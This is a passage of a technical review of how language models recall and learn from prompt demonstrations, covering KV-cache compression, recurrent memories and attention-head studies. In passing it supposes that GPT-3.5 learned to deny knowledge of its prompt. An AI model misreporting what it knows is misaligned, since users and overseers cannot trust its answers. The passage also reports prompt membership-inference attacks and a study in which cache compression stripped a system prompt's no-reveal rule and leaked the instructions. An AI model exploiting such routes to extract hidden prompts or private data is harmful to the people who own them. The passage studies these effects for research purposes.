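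An AUC of 0.887 still leaves many individual cases uncertain. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of examples that weren't in the prompt, the simpler attack caught 26.5% of those that were. It was also weaker against a 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma. All prompts contained a single demonstration, so the experiments can't show whether the risk falls with more demonstrations, as it did in the earlier work. Kulkarni and colleagues found that combining answers from several prompts with different demonstrations makes detection much harder.

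This attack tests the search engine as well as the model. A five-word beginning may be too short for the search to find the matching document, in which case the demonstration isn't in the prompt. A low score for short beginnings may therefore have nothing to do with how well the model retrieves from its cache.

### Why a failed recall proves little

A model can also fail these tests because of how it responds to the request. On GPT-3.5, the Inquiry test's accuracy was close to chance, although Repeat could still detect demonstrations in the same kind of prompt. The model evidently had access to information that its answers to the direct question didn't reflect. Later training may have taught it to refuse or to deny knowledge when asked about its prompt.

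The results also changed between model versions when Wen and colleagues repeated their tests on four releases of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and early 2024. With one demonstration, Inquiry and Brainwash became less accurate and then recovered in the latest release, while Repeat did better on the newer releases. If the newer models had simply stored less of their demonstrations, all three tests should have become less accurate.

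The wording of the instructions alone can lower a recall score. In one condition of the memory experiments by Wang and colleagues, the instructions told the models to act like human participants and included a reminder that people forget. Most models still repeated all the digits perfectly, but a few, including a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, began to make mistakes at a rate much closer to that of people. The digits were still in the prompt, so a tester who saw only the answers could have mistaken this imitation of forgetting for a limit on memory.

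To rule out refusal or misunderstanding as the cause of an error, a recall test needs some items that the model gets right. If the model names the correct cities for nineteen countries and gets only Japan wrong, with the same wording each time, those causes are unlikely. The model probably failed to find or read the entry for Japan, since a complete cache very probably still stores it.

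## What is lost when the cache is made smaller?

Engineers compress caches to save memory, but compression can remove the entry needed to pass a recall test. Compression also tests which entries the model needs for each ability. If a server deletes nine tenths of the cache and the model still answers "Nairobi", the model didn't need the deleted entries for that answer.

A correct answer after cache entries are deleted doesn't prove that the deleted content was irrelevant. The remaining entries may contain information from the deleted ones, or the answer may come from the model's weights. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because attention weights add up to one, so deleting an entry raises the weights of the others. If a head had put 0.7 on Lima and 0.3 on Tokyo, deleting Lima would raise Tokyo's weight to 1. That extra weight on Tokyo could cause the error, even if the model could have answered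 correctly without Lima.

### Three ways to shrink it

Eviction deletes the keys and values of some tokens, often different tokens in each layer and head. The keep ratio is the share of the cache that remains. (Some researchers report the share deleted, but all ratios here are shares kept.)

Quantisation keeps an entry for every token but stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cache to a quarter of its size but can make similar vectors identical. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines quantisation with eviction. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the cache for 124,000 tokens took 16.3 GB. Using 4-bit numbers and deleting 70% of the entries reduced this to 1.2 GB, and average performance over 12 datasets hardly changed. Because the test used 4-bit caches throughout, it is better evidence that eviction does little further damage to a quantised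 cache than that quantisation itself does none.

The third approach replaces the cache with a smaller one found by training. Its entries needn't correspond to any tokens in the text.

### Recall as the criterion for eviction

Many eviction methods keep the entries that get the most attention from the question at the end of the prompt. The resulting cache works for that question but not for the next one. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Kim and colleagues found that one such method, SnapKV, did well when it compressed the cache afresh for each question, but its accuracy fell sharply when it reused the cache compressed for the first question.

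KVzip, their own method, chooses entries before any question arrives, by having the model reread the text:

1. Run prefill on the context to fill the cache.
2. Divide the context into chunks of about 2,000 tokens.
3. For each chunk, give the model the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the chunk itself. From the second chunk on, the instruction also quotes the last eight tokens of the preceding chunk, to mark the starting point.
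4. Record how much attention each cached entry gets from this second copy.
5. Rank the entries of all layers and heads together, keep the highest-scoring share and delete the rest.

The model doesn't write anything in step 3. It gets the correct text at every position, as in training, so a single pass per chunk is enough. For one key-value head in one layer, the score of the entry at position $j$ is

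$$S_j = \max_{g,\,i} A_{g,i,j},$$

where $A_{g,i,j}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ of the second copy gives to position $j$, and $g$ runs over the attention heads that share this set of keys and values. Taking the maximum protects an entry that only one token needs.

Suppose the context contains "Peru: Oslo". When the model reaches the colon after "Peru" in the second copy of the context, it has to predict "Oslo", and heads that copy from the prompt will attend strongly to the first "Oslo". For "France: Paris", the weights already supply the answer, so attention to the first "Paris" may be weaker. Kim and colleagues found that attention is much sparser during rereading than during prefill, which they attribute partly to knowledge already in the model's weights. A low score therefore means that the model hardly needed to attend to an entry, which may still store a lot.

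KVzip's rationale is that if a model can repeat the whole context from the smaller cache, a server could feed that text back in and rebuild the original cache. But KVzip computes its scores with the full cache and then deletes entries, without testing whether the model can still repeat the text.

Qwen2.5-7B maintained its performance with 30% of the cache kept on tasks that require finding sentences, keys or code functions, except for one string-retrieval test called Retr.Prefix-Suffix. It did so with 20–30% kept on tasks that require understanding a text, and with 10% kept on a summarising task and several tasks with repetitive contexts. The older methods lost accuracy on the retrieval tasks when they deleted just a tenth of the cache. Rereading only the first or last tenth of the text gave worse results than rereading all of it.

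In one example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a person's phone number from the context when it had the full cache, but gave the correct number after compression left 40% of the cache. The full cache also held the number, but the refusal hid it, so removing entries can raise a recall score.

### Rereading everything at a 3% keep ratio

A 30% cache saves a factor of about three. Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, studies keep ratios of 3–5%, where the results look very different. His main test is RULER-4K, a set of 13 tasks on contexts of about 4,000 tokens, many of which ask for a fact hidden in unrelated text. He compares three methods that all have the model reread something and keep what it attends to:

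- KVzip+, a refinement of KVzip, rereads the whole text. It also takes into account how much each entry contributes to a head's output.
- KV², by Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), in *KV²*, first picks out informative tokens with a cheap score and rereads only those.
- Attic-KV, Shi's method, rereads a selection whose size depends on the text. It also has the model write six likely questions and answer them with quotations from the text, then rereads these too.

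Qwen3-8B scored 96.5 with the full cache. With the compressed caches it scored as follows:

| Keep ratio | KVzip+ | KV² | Attic-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.0 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| 5% | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| 3% | 31.5 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

Shi argues that a cache keeps what the model rehearses. Almost every token in natural text is somewhat unpredictable, so having the model reread everything spreads the cache budget over the whole document. When KVzip+ kept 5% of the cache, it kept 5.7% to 7.1% of the answer's entries in seven of eight retrieval tasks, hardly more than it kept of other text.

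To check whether 5% of the cache is too little, Shi had the model rehearse the question together with its correct answer. The resulting cache scored 93.5, against 94.7 for the full cache on the same development set. Rehearsing the question alone gave 47.0. While reading a question, the model attends to the words the question mentions, and it attends to the answer only when it has to produce it.

This shows that a 5% cache has room for any one answer, but not that a single cache of that size could hold the answers to every possible question, because the entries were chosen for a particular answer. When the text contained few facts, rehearsing all of them did work, with scores of 98.5 to 100 on those tasks. But on two RULER tasks whose contexts are lists of keys and values, Attic-KV kept the answer's entries no more often than chance.

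Those lists are the closest thing in the test to "France: Quito; Japan: Oslo; Peru: Tunis". When any pair may be tested, all of the text is relevant, so rereading everything is the right rehearsal. Attic-KV typically does this in contexts with ten or more facts. Shi's title is therefore too sweeping. His results show that full rehearsal wastes a small budget when most of the text is irrelevant, as it is in many documents but not in a well-made few-shot prompt.

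Rereading also takes time. *EchoPress* (2026) reports that KVzip adds 2.1 to 2.2 times the prefill time, and proposes a faster way to approximate the second reading.

### Demonstrations under compression

Few-shot prompts with worked reasoning are sensitive to cache eviction. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, tested six eviction methods on world knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and safety. Performance in all five areas held steady when more than 40% of the cache was kept. Below that, world knowledge and common sense declined least, while arithmetic accuracy fell from about 75% to under 50% once less than 20% was kept.

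The tasks that gained most from worked examples were also the most sensitive to compression. Arithmetic performance improved by 50.41% when the prompt included demonstrations with reasoning. This suggests that scores on knowledge questions held up under compression because the model answers them from its weights and loses little when the demonstrations disappear. If so, we can learn almost nothing from those stable scores about how much of the demonstrations the cache still holds.

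The length of the prompt also matters. When the keep ratio fell from 30% to 10%, accuracy dropped from 50% to 5% with one demonstration, and from 75% to 50% with eight. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by redundancy, since a model with eight examples depends less on any one of them. That is plausible, but a tenth of a one-shot prompt is also a much smaller cache than a tenth of an eight-shot prompt. Because they define the ratio over the whole input, the one-shot cache may also have lost parts of the question, which good examples can't make up for.

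ChunkKV, which keeps runs of neighbouring tokens together, was the most stable method when less than 10% of the cache was kept, in tests with 50 demonstrations and prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations should stay whole because a solution with missing steps is of little use. Their own method, ShotKV, keeps or drops each demonstration as a unit and improved accuracy by 9–18% on tasks that require long outputs.

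Keeping blocks together works poorly for finding isolated facts, though. When Shi used KVzip+'s scores to keep fixed blocks, in the style of ChunkKV, the RULER-4K score was 22.5, compared with 58.6 when he kept single entries (presumably both at his standard 5% budget). Blocks preserve the steps of a solution, while single entries preserve scattered names and numbers, so neither method preserves more information in general.

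Shi's results by type of task show a similar but less consistent pattern. At 5%, he added Attic-KV's rehearsal to KVgrad, a method that scores entries with gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score for questions about a single document from 33.2 to 39.0 but lowered the few-shot score from 56.7 to 53.9. In Qwen3-8B, both scores rose.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how the model was trained. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write out long reasoning was still about 60% accurate at a keep ratio of 10%, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version fell from 80% to about 50%. This may be because a model that reasons at length stores many of the intermediate steps in the newer part of the cache, which holds its own output.

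### Following an instruction and repeating it

Compression can also remove one part of a prompt and leave another nearly intact. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using instructions that a program can check. As compression increased, some kinds of instruction failed much earlier than others, especially when a prompt contained several. This happens partly because some instructions are harder to follow from fragments, and partly because the methods delete more entries from some instructions than from others.

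In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used a system prompt containing an instruction not to reveal the model's instructions, followed by a directive about how to answer. They compressed only this prompt, then tested whether the model followed the directive and, separately, how much of the directive's text it revealed when a user asked for it.

The models still followed the directive well after the methods had deleted most of the cache. As the keep ratio fell, the models at first revealed more of the directive, because the methods had deleted much of the ban on revealing it. At the lowest keep ratios they revealed less again because, according to Chen and colleagues, they had lost too much of the directive to reproduce it. When the order of the ban and the directive was reversed, the models stopped following the directive much sooner, because the methods now deleted more of its entries.

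So in the original order, a model could still follow an instruction from a compressed cache that no longer let it repeat the wording. This test comes close to measuring recall and use on the same cache, but the ban on revealing the text suppresses recall at high keep ratios, so the recall score doesn't show how much text the model could have repeated.

None of these compression studies measures verbatim recall and few-shot accuracy on the same compressed set of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues test both exact retrieval and in-context learning, but on different contexts. A direct test would compress the cache of a few-shot prompt once at each keep ratio, then ask the model to answer a new query and to recall the label of one of the demonstrations.

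For simple tasks, a smaller cache should impair recall before it impairs the model's ability to infer the rule. Suppose a prompt pairs twenty inputs with labels that follow an easy rule, and a server keeps only five whole demonstrations in the cache. The model can probably still infer the rule from those five. If each label were drawn at random from ten cities, the model could recall a quarter of the pairs and guess the rest, for an expected score of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 32.5\%$, unless later cache entries contain traces of the missing pairs. For long worked solutions, the order could reverse, because the model might still recall particular numbers from a cache with scattered gaps but lose the reasoning that connects them.

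### Small caches made by training

Eviction can only keep entries that the model computed for a full-length cache, but training can produce entries that hold more information. *KV-DISTILL* (Chari, Qin and Van Durme, 2025) trains a small network to choose which tokens to keep. An adapted copy of the model then processes the context, using extra weights that let the chosen tokens take in information from the tokens that will be dropped. The original model answers from this shortened cache, and the training brings its next-token probabilities close to those it would give with the full cache. After further training on one kind of text, the method could shorten contexts by up to 99% while preserving performance on the tasks tested.

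A cartridge goes further and has no connection to particular tokens. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, describe how to make one for a document $x$. The model reads a passage $\tilde x$ of the document and writes conversations $s$ about it. Gradient descent then adjusts the keys and values of a small cache $C$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(s,\tilde x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde x, s_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid C, s_{<t})\big),$$

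so that the model predicts each token of the conversations as if it had the passage in front of it. The weights of the model don't change. This is the reverse of Wu and Shomali's experiment, which left the cache as it was and trained the reader.

A model answers questions about a document better with a cartridge than with an evicted cache of similar size. But when a user asks about something unrelated, such as Saturn, the model may claim that the document supplies the answer or invent a quotation from it. Laguna and colleagues found that cartridges disturb unrelated answers even more than the full document does. In an ordinary cache, a head can give irrelevant entries almost no weight, but nothing in the formula above trains a cartridge to be ignored when it is irrelevant. Adding some general conversations to the training largely fixed the problem, as did a filter that removes the cartridge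 when the question seems unrelated.

The more important result about what the cache must hold is that the same task can need a large cache or a tiny one, depending on how the model carries it out. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for almost any function from texts to vectors. One of its examples is a model that reports the share of each symbol in a string. For the string "aab", with values $(1,0)$ for a and $(0,1)$ for b, a head that attends equally to all positions outputs the average, $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, which gives the correct shares.

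If a single entry holding this average replaces the three entries and another b is added, the head averages two entries instead of four and outputs $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ instead of the correct $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Setting the single value to $(1,0)$ corrects this case, but no single value works for every continuation. With $(1,0)$, adding two b's instead of one gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, when the output should be $(\tfrac25, \tfrac35)$.

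A model with the same architecture can avoid the problem with a single compressed entry if that entry holds the counts, two a's and one b, and the length of the string, and a later MLP uses the length to correct the average. The task requires only the counts for both models, so the first model fails because of how it computes the answer, not because it lacks information.

Gelberg and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models further with part of the cache hidden. Retrieval from compressed caches improved by up to 68%, and performance with the full cache stayed about the same. An ordinary model's collapse when only 3% of the cache is kept is therefore partly due to its training.

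### What no choice of entries can guarantee

Some losses don't depend on the method. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, consider a single attention head whose cache a server must reduce to $K$ entries before it knows the attention query vectors to come. Let $V$ be the greatest length a value can have, and let $T$ measure how much the entries differ in their effect on the head's output. For every $K \ge 50$ and every $T$ between $V^2$ and $V^2K$, there are caches of only $2K$ entries for which any such method has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

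$$c\,\frac{T}{K},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. At the top of the range this is $cV^2$, which is as large as errors can get, apart from the constant. If the server knows which query vectors to expect, the same caches allow compression with no error at all.

Suppose a list has 100 arbitrary pairs and the cache has room for 50. If the 50 countries users will ask about are known in advance, the server can keep those pairs and still answer every question. Otherwise, whichever 50 it keeps, users may ask only about the others. Choosing the pairs at random protects against this worst case, but each question still has a 50% chance of being about a deleted pair. The theorem also covers methods that merge entries or change their weights, so these methods don't remove the problem in general.

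The bound describes the worst case and requires attention sharp enough to pick out single tokens. Shrinking the cache does less harm on ordinary documents. Haverbeck and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on questions about very long texts. It answered 37.0% correctly with the full cache and 34.3% with a random sample of about 5% of it, a difference well within the margin of error. Because random sampling does this well, the test can't reveal much about which entries matter.

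Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that unless the vectors are very short, generating text with attention takes memory proportional to the number of tokens times the length of the vectors. Their proof allows the keys and values to be any vectors, but a real model computes them from the text, so a server can get around the limit by keeping the text and running prefill again.

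### Memories of fixed size

State-space models such as Mamba, and models with linear attention, have a state of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed by counting that such a model can't copy arbitrarily long texts. If the state can take $|S|$ different values and the text is a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, the chance of an error in the copy is at least

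$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

A three-bit state has eight possible values, but there are sixteen four-letter strings of a's and b's. Each state leads to one output, so the model copies at least eight of the strings incorrectly.

Real states are much larger. A list that assigns one of ten cities to each of twenty countries takes only 67 bits to record, since there are $10^{20}$ possible lists. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens. So when a recurrent model fails on a short list, the likely cause is how it has learned to write to and read from its state.

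In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Among pretrained models, the Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

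Newer recurrent models correct their memory as they write. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, describe the rule behind the memories in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two recent open models. Leaving out gradual decay, the state is a matrix $M$ that changes with each new key $k_t$ and value $x_t$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,(x_t^\top - k_t^\top M_{t-1})$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value the memory would have returned for that key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of that difference to correct.

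For a small example, let the values be single numbers and set $\beta_t = 1$. Peru has the key $(1,0)$ and the value 5, and Japan has the key $(0,1)$ and the value 3, so the memory is $(5,3)$ and returns both correctly. A third country has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value 10. Before the update, the memory returns 5.4 for this key, so the rule adds 4.6 times the key and gets $(7.76, 6.68)$. The memory now returns 10 for the new country, but 7.76 for Peru and 6.68 for Japan. With this memory, unlike a cache, a later demonstration can alter what was stored for an earlier one whenever their keys overlap. In two dimensions, no more than two keys can avoid overlapping.

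Hejabi and colleagues' own design, Voltic, adjusts the strength of each write according to how uncertain the memory is in different directions. It beat the other models in recall tests where pairs changed or contained errors. On prompts longer than those in training, small language models that used Voltic also retrieved more than models with the earlier gated memories.

A memory can also outlast the prompt. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) writes into a table of vectors built into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The table is neither a cache nor a recurrent state, and the model looks up its vectors using the last two or three tokens. A small trained network turns each new text into changes to the table, while the rest of the model stays the same. After a long series of tasks, two versions of the method correctly answered 103 (23%) and 112 (25%) of the 448 examples they had written into the table.

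The memory may contribute little even to these low figures. The same two versions answered 125 and 129 of 448 test items, so storing an example gave them no visible advantage. An earlier prototype, trained specifically to answer questions, retrieved all 16 facts from memory in a small test, but when Wu rephrased the question, it did no better than with an empty memory. This is probably because the table's addresses depend on the exact tokens, so the model looks up different rows when the wording changes.

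## Do models that recall their demonstrations also learn from them?

A model could recall every city in a list of arbitrary pairs and still be bad at learning a new task from examples. It could also do the task while paying little attention to each example's content. Min and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2022, when they found that random labels in the examples hardly lower accuracy.

This result rules out the possibility that the models simply copied the label of the demonstration most like the query. With two equally common labels assigned at random, a model doing that would be right only half the time. Accuracy barely fell, so the models must have relied mostly on something that random labels leave intact. Min and colleagues point to the set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format. When the model had no other way of knowing the possible labels,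 even replacing the labels with random English words worked better than leaving them out.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Later work explained the finding by dividing in-context learning into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify which task to do from those it learned in training. In task learning, it uses them to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs that its weights don't contain. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, credits this distinction to a 2023 paper by Pan and colleagues. Random labels destroy the mapping but leave most of the clues for recognition, so accuracy drops little when the task is familiar and the labels are ordinary words such as "positive". With "foo" and "bar" as labels, random assignment would leave nothing to learn, and accuracy should fall to chance.

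Learning from demonstrations also depends on model size and the task. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that smaller models rely heavily on the meaning of the label words, while large ones can learn labels unrelated to the inputs. In Bakalova and colleagues' experiments, wrong pairings did far more harm when the task involved capitals than when it involved athletes' sports.

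Niu and colleagues tested learning with material that no model could have memorised in training. In one task, each demonstration is a string of random tokens followed by an arrow and the token from one fixed position, say the second. The model has to give the token from the same position in a new string. The Pythia models could follow patterns like this, so their in-context learning goes beyond recognising familiar text. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens. A general procedure for copying the second item would work equally well on any token, so the models had learned something less abstract.

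### What each prompt requires

The capitals prompt needs recognition and almost no recall, since Nairobi comes from the model's weights. A list of arbitrary pairs needs the opposite. Other prompts fall in between:

| Prompt | What the model must find in it | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Peru: Lima; Kenya: | No particular pair | Which known relation the pairs share |
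| France: Quito; Japan: Oslo; Peru: Tunis; Japan: | The city next to Japan | Only that it should repeat the earlier answer |
| Sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", then a new sentence | The label of a similar sentence | Which kind of similarity counts |
| 14 + 5: 24; 30 + 2: 37; 8 + 9: 22; 21 + 6: | The numbers in several examples | A new rule (add the numbers, then add 5) |

A model that can only look things up would always get Oslo right, but it has no entry for Kenya's capital and might answer Lima. A model that can only apply a relation would answer Nairobi, but in an arbitrary list with ten equally likely cities, it would pick the right city for Japan only a tenth of the time.

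If one intervention gave a real model the first profile and another gave it the second, that would be a double dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, where it describes two patients who have each lost an ability the other has kept. It is much better evidence for separate mechanisms than a single loss, which may only mean that one task is harder.

### Good at replaying an episode, poor at learning from many

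Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *LMAct*, tested something close to this on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. The prompts were up to a million tokens long and contained up to 512 recorded episodes of an expert playing chess, tic-tac-toe or an Atari game, solving crosswords, moving through a grid or controlling a simulated cheetah. The model then had to act in a new episode from a different starting position.

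A control experiment put one episode in the prompt and started the model from the same position, so that it could succeed by copying the expert's actions. Every model except o1-mini did this well on all the tasks. But in most cases, extra episodes improved performance little in new situations. In chess, the models nearly always lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish, no matter how many expert games the prompt contained. On the cheetah task, one or two episodes helped most models, but more made them worse.

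So a model can follow a recorded episode and still not learn the skill it shows. This is hardly surprising for chess, since a person who had memorised a few hundred games would soon reach a position that none of them contained and would have to work out a good move. The control is also easier than the main test, since a model that can find the right move in a single episode may not be able to find it among hundreds.

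There were exceptions. Gemini models improved steadily in the grid when the prompt gave positions as coordinates, and both o1-preview and o1-mini reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 episodes. o1-mini was also the only model that did badly at replay, so it comes close to the opposite pattern of learning from demonstrations but copying them poorly. However, it surely knew tic-tac-toe already, and its replay failures may have had other causes. All these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

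### Five hundred examples of a rule

A model's score when it is told the rule gives a useful standard for how well it uses examples. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, changed the rules of school arithmetic in nine ways, such as exchanging the meanings of + and ×, reversing the digits of every number, or adding a constant to every result. The models got either worked examples without the rule or the rule without examples. These are some of the accuracies (in percent):

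| Model | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

About 20% of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic. Excluding them lowers Qwen2.5 72B's score to 44.1% when it is given examples, but doesn't change its score when it is given the rule.

Most of the tested models did better with a one-sentence explanation than with hundreds of examples. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples, so the gap is a weakness of particular models, not of few-shot prompts in general. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's written reasoning helps it work through the unfamiliar rules. Such reasoning would also let it return to individual examples and test a guess against them.

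They didn't ask the models to recall any examples, so poor retrieval could explain the low scores. One control makes this unlikely. They replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 might become 5 A 4, and again let the models work out each operation from examples. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% right, compared with 28.8% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. With 512 examples, the figures were 99.6% and about 44.5%. The two kinds of prompt have the same layout and are almost equally long, so finding an example should be about equally hard in both. But when familiar symbols swap meanings, the model also has to override the meanings it already knows.

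The strange examples did affect the models' answers. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic 14.5% of the time when they all followed the same rule, compared with 44.5% when each followed a different one, but it still didn't find the rule. These percentages count only questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also had another model turn the explanations behind wrong answers into short programs. In 91.2% of the wrong answers with 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B had correctly applied the rule it stated, but that rule was the intended one in only 0.6%. Some rules are hard even when explained. With 512 examples and an explanation, the same model got only 43.6% right when it had to convert results to another number base. On reversed digits, by contrast, adding the explanation to the 512 examples raised accuracy from 24.9% to 85.3%.

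### When looking up an example is enough

Sometimes recall is the task itself, so any change in recall is also a change in task accuracy. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on associative recall, where the model sees a list of pairs and must then give the partner of one item. An induction head solves this task. The ability appeared suddenly during training, and later when the prompt had more pairs or the vocabulary was larger. Their analysis of a simpler task suggests why. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so the one useful token contributes little to the output at first, and the model gets only a weak signal for learning where to attend.

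Classification with many examples may also depend largely on lookup. Suppose customers' requests fall into 100 equally common categories, and a model can label a request only if it finds an earlier one from the same category. With $n$ randomly chosen demonstrations, the chance that the prompt contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 10% for ten demonstrations and 87% for 200. Accuracy would climb steeply with the length of the prompt even though the model had learned no general rule for sorting requests. The matching heads that Gao and Gao found could do this kind of lookup.

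Ruoss and colleagues cite 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues and by Jiang, Irvin and colleagues in which hundreds or thousands of examples improved results on tasks that need no interaction. Lookup could explain part of those gains. One could test this by removing the few examples most similar to each query and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Random labels would provide a second test, because they should greatly lower the accuracy of a model that copies labels from similar examples. Min and colleagues found that random labels had only a small effect, which suggests that lookup contributed little in their prompts, where the labels were mostly meaningful words and the model may not have needed them to tell the classes apart.

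### Heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, switched off particular attention heads to test whether recall and task learning use different parts of the network, because behaviour alone can't establish this. Their prompts list ten numbered words and then counterparts for the first nine, leaving the model to supply the tenth. The counterpart can be a translation, a synonym, an antonym or the same word. In a nonsense version, the items are random tokens and the model has to copy them.

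They looked for two kinds of attention head. Token heads are the familiar induction heads, which promote the next token. When the text repeats a multi-token word, concept heads promote the token after that. For "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", a concept head already promotes "ax" before the model has written "w", which suggests that the head carries the whole word. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the end of the word.

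To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over unrelated documents. In Llama 2 7B, the two removals had clearly different effects:

| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Survives | Survive |
| Concept heads | Survives | Survives | Accuracy drops |

The model can still copy English words after either kind of head is removed, because the other kind can copy them too. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and prompted the model to repeat a literary sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing. A recall test that accepts only exact wording would count both outputs as failures, although the model had retrieved most of the meaning.

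Concept heads and token heads were less separate in other models. In OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia 6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on much less text.

These results distinguish two forms of recall more than they distinguish recall from learning. To translate the tenth word, the model still has to find that word in the first list. Function-vector heads carry the task, and removing them caused a large drop in performance on the tasks that token heads can't do alone.

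Transplanting head outputs between prompts shows this division of labour more directly. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama 2 7B often gave the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. Concept heads thus control which word the model translates, and function-vector heads control the language of the answer. However, the second transplant failed for the Spanish and Japanese prompts. The word also came from the query in these experiments, so they don't test memory for the demonstrations.

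### Do induction heads matter for the task?

Yin and Steinhardt compared how much induction heads and function-vector heads contribute to few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads and tested each model on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. At first, removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it the most.

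Some heads score high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, removing one kind of head while keeping the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

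The study didn't test copying directly. Its closest measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which reflects how much the model benefits from earlier text in general. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, but the difference shrank with model size. Few-shot accuracy showed the opposite pattern. These results are suggestive, but predicting a later token in ordinary text is very different from recalling a demonstration. Four of the 19 tasks also included questions about pairs stated in the prompt, so the average accuracy includes some recall.

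In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Learning to copy may therefore help a model learn to represent tasks, even if the finished model no longer needs the same heads for both.

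### Schema and binding

Kim makes the most explicit claim of a double dissociation. The task schema is the kind of task, such as naming a person's sport. A binding is a specific pair from the prompt, such as Tim and basketball, which is what a recall test asks for. The experiments covered eight transformers and one Mamba model, with 370 million to 13 billion parameters, and used two kinds of transplant:

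- **Schema:** Run a prompt that pairs people with foods, and save the output of a late MLP at the last position. Put it in the same place in a prompt that pairs people with sports, and check whether the total probability of 50 food words rises.
- **Binding:** Run a prompt in which Tim goes with basketball, and save the whole residual vector at the last position. Put it in a prompt in which Tim goes with tennis, and check whether "basketball" becomes the most likely answer.

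The first transplant worked in 100% of trials and the second in 62%. On the sports task, an MLP output taken from another prompt for the same task preserved an average of 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect across the eight transformers. The figure can exceed 100% because the transplant sometimes strengthens the effect. An output from a different task preserved 0.9%. The late MLPs therefore seem to carry information about the type of answer, independent of individual pairs.

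The comparison between 100% and 62% is much weaker evidence. The schema transplant counts as a success if it raises the probability of food words at all, while the binding transplant has to produce one exact word. The binding transplant was also at layer 22 of a 24-layer model, where the vector may already contain "basketball" as a finished answer. The binding test couldn't show whether the schema survived, because both prompts had the same task, and Kim doesn't report whether the model could still recall the pairs after the schema transplant.

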